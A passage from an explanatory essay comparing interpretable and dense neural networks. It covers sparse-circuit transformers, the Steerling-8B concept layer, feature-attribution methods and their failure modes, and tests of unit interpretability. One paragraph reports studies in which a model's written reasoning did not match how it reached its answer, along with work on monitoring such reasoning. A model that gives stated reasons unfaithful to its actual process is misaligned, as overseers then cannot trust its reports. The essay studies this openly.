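1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the list. When a node is off, its output stays fixed at its average over the training text.
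2. They trained the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. An on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, so they used the slope of a smooth curve in its place.
3. They looked for the smallest set of nodes that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right answer. The circuit's size is the number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect these nodes.

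Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one of about the same pretraining loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When they switched off only a task's circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on that task collapsed. The size comparison is made at about equal accuracy, as defenders of deep networks ask, and the model built for interpretability clearly does better. But both models are transformers, so the result doesn't show how a transformer compares with any classical model.

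The team also found that, with the total size fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the loss worse, which moves the model along the accuracy-interpretability frontier. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, which moves the frontier. If a model has twice as many neurons and the same number of connections, each neuron has half as many connections on average, so it is easier to trace. The wider model can also represent anything the narrower one could, because training has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights.

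Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save them no work. Gao and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce this gap somewhat, but they argue that models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the capabilities of leading models. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

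Gao and colleagues would rather use sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones than to build products. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the training cost "terrible" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train a special model in order to get clean circuits. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark.

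### Two circuits

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full.

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One, the detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head decides how much weight to give each earlier token by multiplying a number from the current token, the query, by a number from the earlier token, the key. The query is practically constant and the key comes from the detector, so the opening mark gets most of the weight.
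3. The head copies the classifier's output from the opening mark to the current position. A positive number raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative number raises that of a single one.

If the opening mark is double, the classifier outputs +1, and the head gives the mark 90 percent of its weight, then about +0.9 arrives at the end of the string. With a single mark it would be about −0.9. A programmer could check this in a few minutes, which is hardly ever possible with a behaviour of a dense model. However, the account doesn't fully describe the two neurons and the head's two channels, because the circuit uses only 9 of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. Only some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

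A circuit for lists gave a better test of whether the team had understood the model. In Python, a list inside a list needs two closing brackets. To work out how deeply the current list is nested, the model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 50 tokens give only 0.04, so if this explanation is right, the model should close only one bracket at the end of a long nested list.

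Gao and colleagues found that the complete, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close two brackets on a flat list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment earlier in the code. The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar capability. An explanation that predicts mistakes nobody has yet seen is much more convincing than one that only sounds plausible. However, they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They could explain only part of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set.

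### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit that performs a task may not work the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three tasks in English, and the main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin.

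Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but the model should have had no circuit for the nonsense task. Pruning had apparently assembled one from parts that have other functions in the full model.

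Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit can get all of these right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second name alone. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss found only the circuit that uses the second name. That circuit fails when the genders match, so someone who understood it fully would still be wrong about how the model works.

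Part of the problem may come from a change that Drori made. Gao and colleagues had replaced the output of a deleted node with its average, while Drori set it to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues call their own test of faithfulness imperfect, and they found that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter one. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The 16-fold figure is still a fair measure of how small a working circuit can be, but it is less certain that each circuit is the one the model uses. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

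### Single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined when individual weights matter, rather than starting from a chosen task as pruning does. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

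To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the rule applies reverses 0.00036 of that increase, the rule accounts for 90 percent of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 percent of the effect, the places where it did not apply accounted for no more than 25 percent, and it applied to at most half of the text. The last column of the table is for the strictest test, which required a rule to pass reliably across ten samples of text that had not been used to write or choose it.

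| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained by Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained by Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The contrast between sparse and dense models grows as the test becomes stricter, which suggests that many of the rules for dense models described the sample of text rather than the weight. The models ranked in the same order when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other language models to write the rules. Their abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 percent, but the figures from the strictest test are safer to use.

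Even in the better sparse model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of the model's parameters have an explanation if one includes the zeros, which do nothing, but explaining how the model works requires an account of the nonzero weights. A rule also shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. However, the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so the test may have missed weights with a clear but more abstract role.

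The test may also be biased against dense models, where hundreds of weights could share the function that one weight has in a sparse model. Larger units may be easier to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. A low score for single weights therefore doesn't rule out understanding a dense model by other means.

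### A concept layer in an 8-billion-parameter model

The company Guide Labs took a different approach and adapted the concept bottleneck to language. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It learns by filling in masked tokens and writes text in blocks instead of strictly one token at a time. The researchers chose this design partly because the model learns to handle missing words. A user can mask a word in the prompt and compare the outputs to find out how much that word mattered. An ordinary language model isn't trained on text with such gaps, so its response to one is hard to interpret.

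The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step, which turns the transformer's list of numbers, h, into a score for every possible token. The layer splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for many more unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. Because the final step is linear, each token's score splits into the same three parts. For example, if the token "goal" has a score of 6.0, named concepts such as "association football" might contribute 3.0, unnamed concepts 2.6 and the remainder 0.4.

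Training needed text with concept labels, and no suitable collection existed, so the company built one. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped these into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. A language model then named the remaining groups, giving 33,732 labels, mostly for topics, with some for tone and other attributes. A smaller model assigned these labels to about 11 billion passages. Steerling was trained to predict each passage's labels as well as its hidden tokens. Other penalties kept the remainder small and discouraged overlap between the unnamed and named concepts.

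The three parts of the equation always add up to h because ε is defined as h minus the other two. Unless someone edits a concept, the layer passes on exactly what it received, and the equation would hold even if the concept names were random. Unlike Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, Steerling can pass on information that its named concepts miss, which probably helps explain why the layer reduces accuracy so little. The model's interpretability depends on how much of each prediction passes through the named concepts and whether their names are right.

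### The measured cost

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer reduces performance by training models with and without it at many sizes, over a thousandfold range of compute. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary language models, which predict one token after another. They report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant across scales for each type of model. The layer makes up 4 percent of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model and would make up less than 1 percent in the largest current models.

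They describe the offset as a shift in the exponents of the scaling laws. If the exponent for loss shifts, the gap between the models would be small but would grow with compute. Suppose loss falls as C^−0.050 without the layer and as C^−0.048 with it. Every thousandfold increase in compute would then raise the interpretable model's loss by another 1.4 percent relative to the other model's. The experiments also stop far below the compute of leading models, so the claim about the largest models is an extrapolation. It has some support, because formulas fitted to the small models predicted the loss of Steerling-8B to within 0.11. That forecast error does not measure how much interpretability raises the loss.

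The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, plus another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. It compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling came within about 10 percent of their average score (about 54 or more if theirs was 60). The concept layer, the smaller amount of training and the choice of a diffusion model may each explain some of the gap. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but the paired models with and without the layer are much better evidence of how much the layer reduces performance.

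This overhead is tiny compared with the factor of 100 to 1,000 for sparse transformers, but Steerling makes much less of the model readable. A sparse circuit covers every step from the input tokens to the output, while Steerling's concept layer makes only the last step readable. A large opaque transformer still computes how strongly each concept is present, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that a person can understand the whole model. Steerling therefore resembles the vision models that add a readable final layer to an opaque network, although its network and layer were trained together.

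### Who checked the concepts

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models were more interpretable on all four of their measures. Improvement on three of these is not very surprising, because training targets them and more compute generally helps a model do what it was trained to do. Training directly minimises two of them, the error in predicting concept labels and the overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Another penalty pushes up the third, concept contribution, which is the share of each score that does not come from the remainder.

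Concept contribution also counts the unnamed concepts. For the token "goal" in the example, it would be 93 percent, although named concepts supply only half the score. A model could do very well on this measure even if almost all of the contribution came from unnamed concepts.

The fourth measure is more informative because training does not target it. A language model rates, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that a concept makes most likely fit the concept's name. A concept called "Mediterranean cuisine", for example, should favour words about food. But a concept can favour the right words and still suffer from leakage, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. They tried to limit leakage by often replacing the model's concept predictions with the correct labels during training, though less often as training went on.

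Nine annotators checked 100 concepts from the library. For each concept, they saw only words that were unusually common in the passages assigned to it, and they tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses, a borderline one in 27 percent and mostly noise in 17 percent. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

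This is decent evidence that the names suit the groups of passages, but it covers only about 0.3 percent of the library, and it tests the labels used in training, not what the trained model does with them. The labels were also fairly loose. On passages the labelling model had not seen, a language model rated the relevance of the labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Guide Labs designed and ran all of these checks itself. In a convincing independent test, people would predict, from the named concepts alone, how the model's output will change when someone edits one of them.

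The model does allow such edits, which Madsen and colleagues call steering. To push the text towards a concept, they add its direction to h in every layer from a chosen point onward. To suppress a concept, they also lower the scores of the tokens it makes more likely. When they simply subtracted the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. They now leave the scores of such words unchanged. Adding a direction in earlier layers also changes what the later layers compute, so the exact sum at the end can't be used to predict what an edit will do.

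### Other designs and written reasoning

Other designs make different parts of a language model readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Tracr, a compiler that translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting model is as easy to understand as the program, but nobody can write a program for open-ended text. They also describe the softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes more neurons respond to a single recognisable concept without worsening the model's predictions. This makes the neurons easier to label but doesn't show how they work together. According to Madsen and colleagues, earlier concept layers for language models relied on short lists of concepts for narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. A simpler classifier might do as well on those tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much accuracy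 is lost by making a model interpretable for open-ended text.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and for most users this text is the most accessible explanation. But Madsen and colleagues point to studies in which a model's stated reasons did not match how it reached its answer, since ordinary training does nothing to make them match. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the written reasoning of most leading models was fairly but not perfectly informative about their behaviour, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but the smaller model uses more compute overall to produce its answers. Developers would need this extra compute every time someone uses the model, whereas most of the extra compute for a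 concept layer is used in training.

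## Tests of methods that score the importance of inputs

Most deep networks have neither a concept layer nor sparse circuits, so their users have to explain them after training, usually with feature attribution scores. Computing these scores works on many kinds of network and does not change the model's accuracy. The claim that deep networks are as interpretable as equally accurate classical models therefore depends heavily on how much people can learn from the scores.

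### How the methods compute scores

Each method takes a trained model f and one input x, such as a loan application or a photograph. The simplest, occlusion, hides one feature at a time, such as a patch of the photograph, and scores the feature by how far the model's output falls.

LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour near an input x. It makes many altered copies of x, runs the network on them, and finds the linear model's weights that best reproduce the network's outputs. A feature's score can then be its weight times its value. The user has to decide how large a region around x the linear model should cover.

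Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the features, and the payoff for a set of features is the model's average output when they have their values from an input x and the others vary as they do in the data. Adding features to the set one at a time moves this payoff from the model's overall average output to its output for x. The size of each step depends on which features are already in the set, so a feature's Shapley value is its average step over all possible orders. With 20 features there are about a million sets to evaluate, so Kernel SHAP, a popular program, estimates the values from a sample of them.

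Gradient methods use the slope of f, which is how fast the output changes as one feature changes. In a deep network the slope can be very noisy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a video of a weightlifter, in which the gradient for "barbell" changed much more quickly than the prediction. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over copies of x with small random changes. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a reference input, often a black image, to x, then multiplies that average by the total change in the feature.

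Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 4 and 2. Other versions of the rule give more weight to positive contributions. On VGG-16, a standard image network, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

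### The case for explaining the most accurate model

In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) write that simple models are commonly believed to be easier to interpret, but that recent explanation techniques have challenged this belief. A later review by Samek and colleagues focuses on post-hoc explanation, typically of the best-performing model. Scientists have often given up accuracy to use linear models, and with this approach they would not have to. It also helps people who have to explain an existing network, because it is difficult to build a readable substitute that matches the network's output on every possible input.

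Pixel-flipping tests whether scores are faithful by removing pixels. It removes the highest-scored pixels first, fills the gaps from the surrounding image, and records the network's output as more pixels disappear. The faster the output falls, the better the scores. On VGG-16 and another standard network, occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP all did much better than a random ranking. This is evidence that the highlighted pixels matter to the network, which a plausible-looking heat map alone would not provide.

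However, a steep fall can have other causes. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends partly on how one removes the features. A photograph with black squares is unlike the training data, and that alone may lower the output. A test of integrated gradients showed a different problem. Removing 10 percent of the pixels from a photograph of a dog eliminated most of the network's score but left the picture looking almost intact. The method had found pixels to which the network was very sensitive, but not everything that made the picture look like a dog.

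Samek and colleagues also used file size to estimate how easy the heat maps were to read. On VGG-16, occlusion maps averaged 698 bytes, LRP maps 1,828 and integrated-gradient maps 5,795. A smaller file means there is less to take in, but it doesn't make a map informative, since a blank map would have the smallest file.

As with a linear model, scores are also easier to interpret when the inputs are meaningful. When Samek and colleagues explained a network that classified speakers as male or female from raw sound waves, the scores were hard to interpret. They then trained a different network on spectrograms of the recordings, which show the strength of each frequency over time. The new scores highlighted recognisable frequency bands, and accuracy rose from 91.7 to 95.9 percent.

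### Two functions with the same scores

The removal test mainly checks whether a method ranks features well, but users often want to know other things, such as what would happen if one feature changed. Suppose two models take the same two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each independently −1 or +1 at random. One model outputs the product x₁·x₂, and the other outputs the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. Both output 1 at (1, 1), and both have a mean output of 0.

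When the model multiplies its inputs, fixing x₁ at 1 while x₂ still varies leaves the average output at 0. If x₂ is already fixed at 1, fixing x₁ at 1 raises the average output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, 0 and 1, which is 0.5. When the model averages its inputs, fixing x₁ at 1 raises the average output by 0.5 whether or not x₂ is already fixed, so the Shapley value of x₁ is also 0.5. The same holds for x₂ in both models.

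If x₁ flips to −1, the product falls to −1 and the average falls to 0. Someone with only the Shapley values cannot tell which will happen. The table includes other methods, with both functions taken as defined for all numbers.

| At (1, 1) | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
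| Gradients | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion, with 0 for a hidden input | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output after x₁ flips | −1 | 0 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients must add up to the difference between the output and a reference value. Here that difference is 1. The product depends on both inputs together, and these methods split the credit equally between them. Gradients have no such constraint. For the product they total 2, so they can't be shares of an output of 1, but they correctly predict the effect of the flip. Changing x₁ by −2 changes the product by −2 × 1 = −2 and the average by −2 × 0.5 = −1. This works because both functions are linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, which is usually not true of a deep network.

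The average is a linear model, so anyone who sees its formula can work out the effect of the flip without any scores.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct pixel scores for a photograph, so researchers set up cases where they know at least part of the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. In another check, they trained networks on shuffled labels. A heat map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that sends only positive signals backwards, gave similar maps even when the upper layers were random. Its maps can look convincing because they trace the edges in the photograph. A map that passes these checks can still give a misleading picture of what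 the weights do.

*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 20 methods could find the relevant columns in five artificial tables of 1,000 rows. In one table, the positive cases form a ring when plotted on two columns. In another, called XOR, they fill two opposite quarters of a square. Two more combine these patterns, and one of those also includes a noisy sum. The fifth comes from a simulated network of causes, where some columns correlate with the outcome without causing it. The researchers added irrelevant columns to the first four tables, for a total of up to 2,048 columns.

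Ten of the methods were feature attributions applied to a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units. If a data set had two relevant columns, a method's result was the share of those two columns that it ranked in its top two. The table gives averages over all data set sizes, and its last row is calculated from those sizes.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
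| Ten attributions, on a network | 24–27% | 52–55% | 33–36% | 55–56% | 14–19% |
| Random forest's own scores | 100% | 55% | 89% | 85% | 21% |
| Shapley values, on the forest | 100% | 40% | 82% | 78% | 29% |
| Random ranking | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% | – |

On the ring data, the attributions did little better than a random ranking. But with more than 32 columns, the networks' predictions were also close to chance. As Passemiers and colleagues note, the poor results don't show that the attributions were unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a network that relies on irrelevant columns would give those columns high scores. Shapley values identified about a quarter of the relevant ring columns when applied to the network and all of them when applied to the forest, which suggests that the network was the main problem.

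The forest was weaker on XOR, which is another form of the product example. Neither column helps on its own, so a tree algorithm that chooses one split at a time measures no benefit from splitting on either. A tree needs only three splits to solve the problem, but Passemiers and colleagues point out that the forest's trees are built with CART, whose rules of thumb are unlikely to find the best tree.

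The benchmark gives an analyst with few rows and many irrelevant columns a reason to try a forest before a network. It is much less informative about a large, well-trained network, where accurate predictions would at least show that the network had learned a real pattern in the data.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the difficulty in the product example arises much more generally. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes near x. A rejected borrower might ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might ask whether its model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

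The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A complete method gives scores that add up to f(x) minus the average output over some reference data. A linear method treats a sum of one-feature functions as separate parts, so that each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also has conditions on the data and the model:

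- The feature can vary continuously around x, and some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the user cares about.
- The model comes from a class rich enough to include suitable functions made of straight pieces, as networks built from max(0, x) do.

The product example is not strictly an instance of the theorem, because its inputs take only two values.

Under these conditions, no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Suppose a user applies such a rule to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with income. If the rule correctly classifies every rising model at least 80 percent of the time, it misclassifies some falling models as rising about 80 percent of the time or more.

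When a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score at f(x) minus the average output. If a model that uses only income gives an applicant a 70 percent chance of approval and the average is 50 percent, income scores 0.2, whether the predicted chance is rising, falling or flat at that income. With more features, Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can choose any behaviour near x and then change the model elsewhere to give the feature any score. So a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores it. The researchers cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit.

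This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature by up to 10 percent of its range and compared the effect with the one predicted from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is of limited practical concern because the experiments treated single pixels as features, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

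Unlike SHAP, gradients are guaranteed to show correctly whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose a 5 percent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 percent, and the output never changes faster than the feature. By their formula, one random trial has at most a 60 percent chance of missing the effect, so five trials have at most an 8 percent chance (0.6⁵) of all missing it. But testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials.

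A bank could therefore answer a borrower's question about income by changing the income on the application and running the network again. This works on any model and does not depend on attribution, which helps the case for deep networks. But the borrower would learn only about the changes the bank tried, while a GAM's income curve shows the effect of any change in income if income appears in no pairwise terms.

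*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions that have only one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. In the product example, giving x₁ and x₂ a joint score of 1 and separate scores of 0 would show that they work only as a pair. But with many features, someone has to find the right groups first.

### When Shapley values match the model

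*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows when Shapley values describe a model exactly. The paper extends the values to groups of features, so an explanation of order 2 scores single features and pairs, and one of order 3 also scores groups of three. If the model is a GAM whose largest interaction involves n features, an explanation of order n recovers its parts. Ordinary Shapley values have order 1, so they recover the parts of a GAM that has no interactions.

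The result depends on how one fills in the features outside S. It holds if one draws them from the data without regard to the features in S, as Kernel SHAP does. If one draws them from similar cases, it holds only if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg checked the result by training a GAM on travel data and running Kernel SHAP on it, and the scores fell almost exactly on the GAM's curve.

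If the model has interactions among more features than the explanation allows, Shapley values divide the effect of each interaction equally among the features involved, as happened with the product. An order-2 explanation would give the product's pair of inputs a score of 1 and each input alone a score of 0, while the average would keep its scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

Samek and colleagues describe a tree-based model of mortality among 14,407 people. The Shapley values for age rose with age, as expected, but they differed among people of the same age, partly because age interacted with sex. The model gave young women a slightly higher risk than young men, but at 60 it gave men a much higher risk than women. The ordinary Shapley values had mixed this effect into the score for age.

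Higher-order explanations soon become impractical. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has about 11 billion pairs of input numbers. Estimating interactions also takes a lot of data, even with few features. On artificial checkerboard patterns with ten features, Bordt and von Luxburg could precisely measure an interaction among three of them. They could reliably detect one among seven, but measuring it would have taken too many samples. In a statistics blog post about a talk by von Luxburg, Jessica concluded that the guarantees hold in simple settings where people don't really need explanations.

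This is a serious problem for the claim that networks are as interpretable as classical models of equal accuracy. If a network has no interactions, Shapley values describe it exactly, but a GAM with the same curves would be just as accurate and would show the whole curves. If the network beats a GAM because it uses interactions, ordinary Shapley values are least informative about those interactions. If all the interactions are pairwise, order-2 explanations could recover them, but so could a GAM with pairwise surfaces. The network has a clear advantage only when it needs interactions among three or more inputs, and in that case low-order Shapley explanations lose information.

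However, interactions don't always make a model hard to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg measured interactions in four kinds of model on four data sets. Nearest-neighbour models had very high degrees of interaction, yet a person can explain their predictions by showing the similar cases they were based on. These models also tended to be less accurate than GAMs without interactions, so more interaction doesn't guarantee better predictions.

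### Scores as a way to find spurious cues

A defender of attribution can reply that scores don't need to describe the whole model. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation is a statistic, a short summary of a complicated function, and should answer a specific question. "Which features are important?" is too vague, and attribution methods often give very different answers to it. A counterfactual explanation answers a clear question about one case, namely what would have to change for the prediction to change.

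Attribution can be used to look for spurious cues, features that predict the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Samek and colleagues describe the best-known success. A leading model in an image recognition competition recognised horses well partly because many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the data, until heat maps showed that the model was relying on them. The model was shallow, not deep, so attribution can be just as useful for other kinds of opaque model.

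Nobody can inspect heat maps for a million photographs, so researchers later automated part of the search with a method called SpRAy. It computes a heat map for every image, standardises the maps and sorts them into clusters, so a person can look at a few typical strategies and some outliers. When applied to VGG-16, SpRAy showed that some "garbage truck" predictions relied on a watermark in the bottom left corner.

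These successes don't conflict with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. When a method highlights a tag, a person can check whether the model relies on it by painting over the tag and running the model again. A missing highlight is much weaker evidence, because the model may still use a feature that gets a low score. People can therefore use attribution to help find faults, but not to show that a model has none.

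Samek and colleagues also used attribution to improve a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The first heat maps were hard to read, so they tried other LRP settings until the maps became clearer. The clearer maps showed that the network treated a broad smile as evidence against being over 60, probably because few older people in its training data were smiling. Choosing settings this way is sensible when looking for ideas to test, but it carries the risk Lipton warned about, of tuning explanations until they please their audience.

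They then trained the network further on about 260,000 photographs of celebrities, in which they expected more of the older people to be smiling. The share of faces it placed in the right age group rose from 56.5 to 63.0 percent, though some of this gain may have come just from having more data. In new heat maps, smiles no longer counted as evidence against old age, but the network now seemed to associate glasses with older men.

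## Tests of tools that look inside a network

Attribution scores connect a network's output to its inputs but don't explain the computation in between. Research on that computation, usually called mechanistic interpretability, often starts with the network's units. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, one filter applied at every position of an image. If a unit responded only to dog fur, a person could treat it almost like a named column in a table. Researchers look for such units and for combinations of units that behave like them, which they call features. They also look for circuits that connect features into a computation.

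Researchers have tested, mostly on image networks, whether training for accuracy also produces units that people can name. If it does, the best networks should become easier to interpret over time, which would strengthen the case for deep networks, but if accuracy comes at the expense of such units, that case would weaken with every better model.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

The first large comparison came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They scored a network in four steps.

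1. They collected images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps.
2. For each unit, they found the level of activation that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all image positions.
3. They marked the areas where the unit exceeds this level and compared them with the areas labelled for each concept. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two cover together.
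4. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. A layer's result is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

The threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough to count the unit as a lamp detector, because 80/1,920 is about 0.042. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted. For readable units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones.

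ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks with more object detectors also tended to be more accurate when Bau and colleagues reused the networks' features to recognise human actions in photographs, which suggests that the better networks were easier to interpret.

But another experiment in the same paper shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee readable units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, and the number of matched concepts fell by 80 percent. Suppose unit a responds to lamps and unit b to dogs. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 each depend on both, so neither matches a single concept. The next layer can undo the mixing, so the network's predictions stay exactly the same. Conversely, tripling the number of units in that layer, along with some changes to the layers after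 it, produced many more detectors and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that models are equally interpretable, even when they are all networks.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used people's judgments instead of labels to test units. They showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. Participants then chose which of two new images activates the unit more strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

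The study covered 767 units in nine models. It collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, a 2014 model with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60 to 85 percent, but people predicted the behavior of units about equally well in every model, and were right around 80 percent of the time. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, so the paper's abstract goes further than the main results when it suggests that modern models sacrifice interpretability for accuracy. Newer models did show a decline in interpretability when participants saw synthetic images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible.

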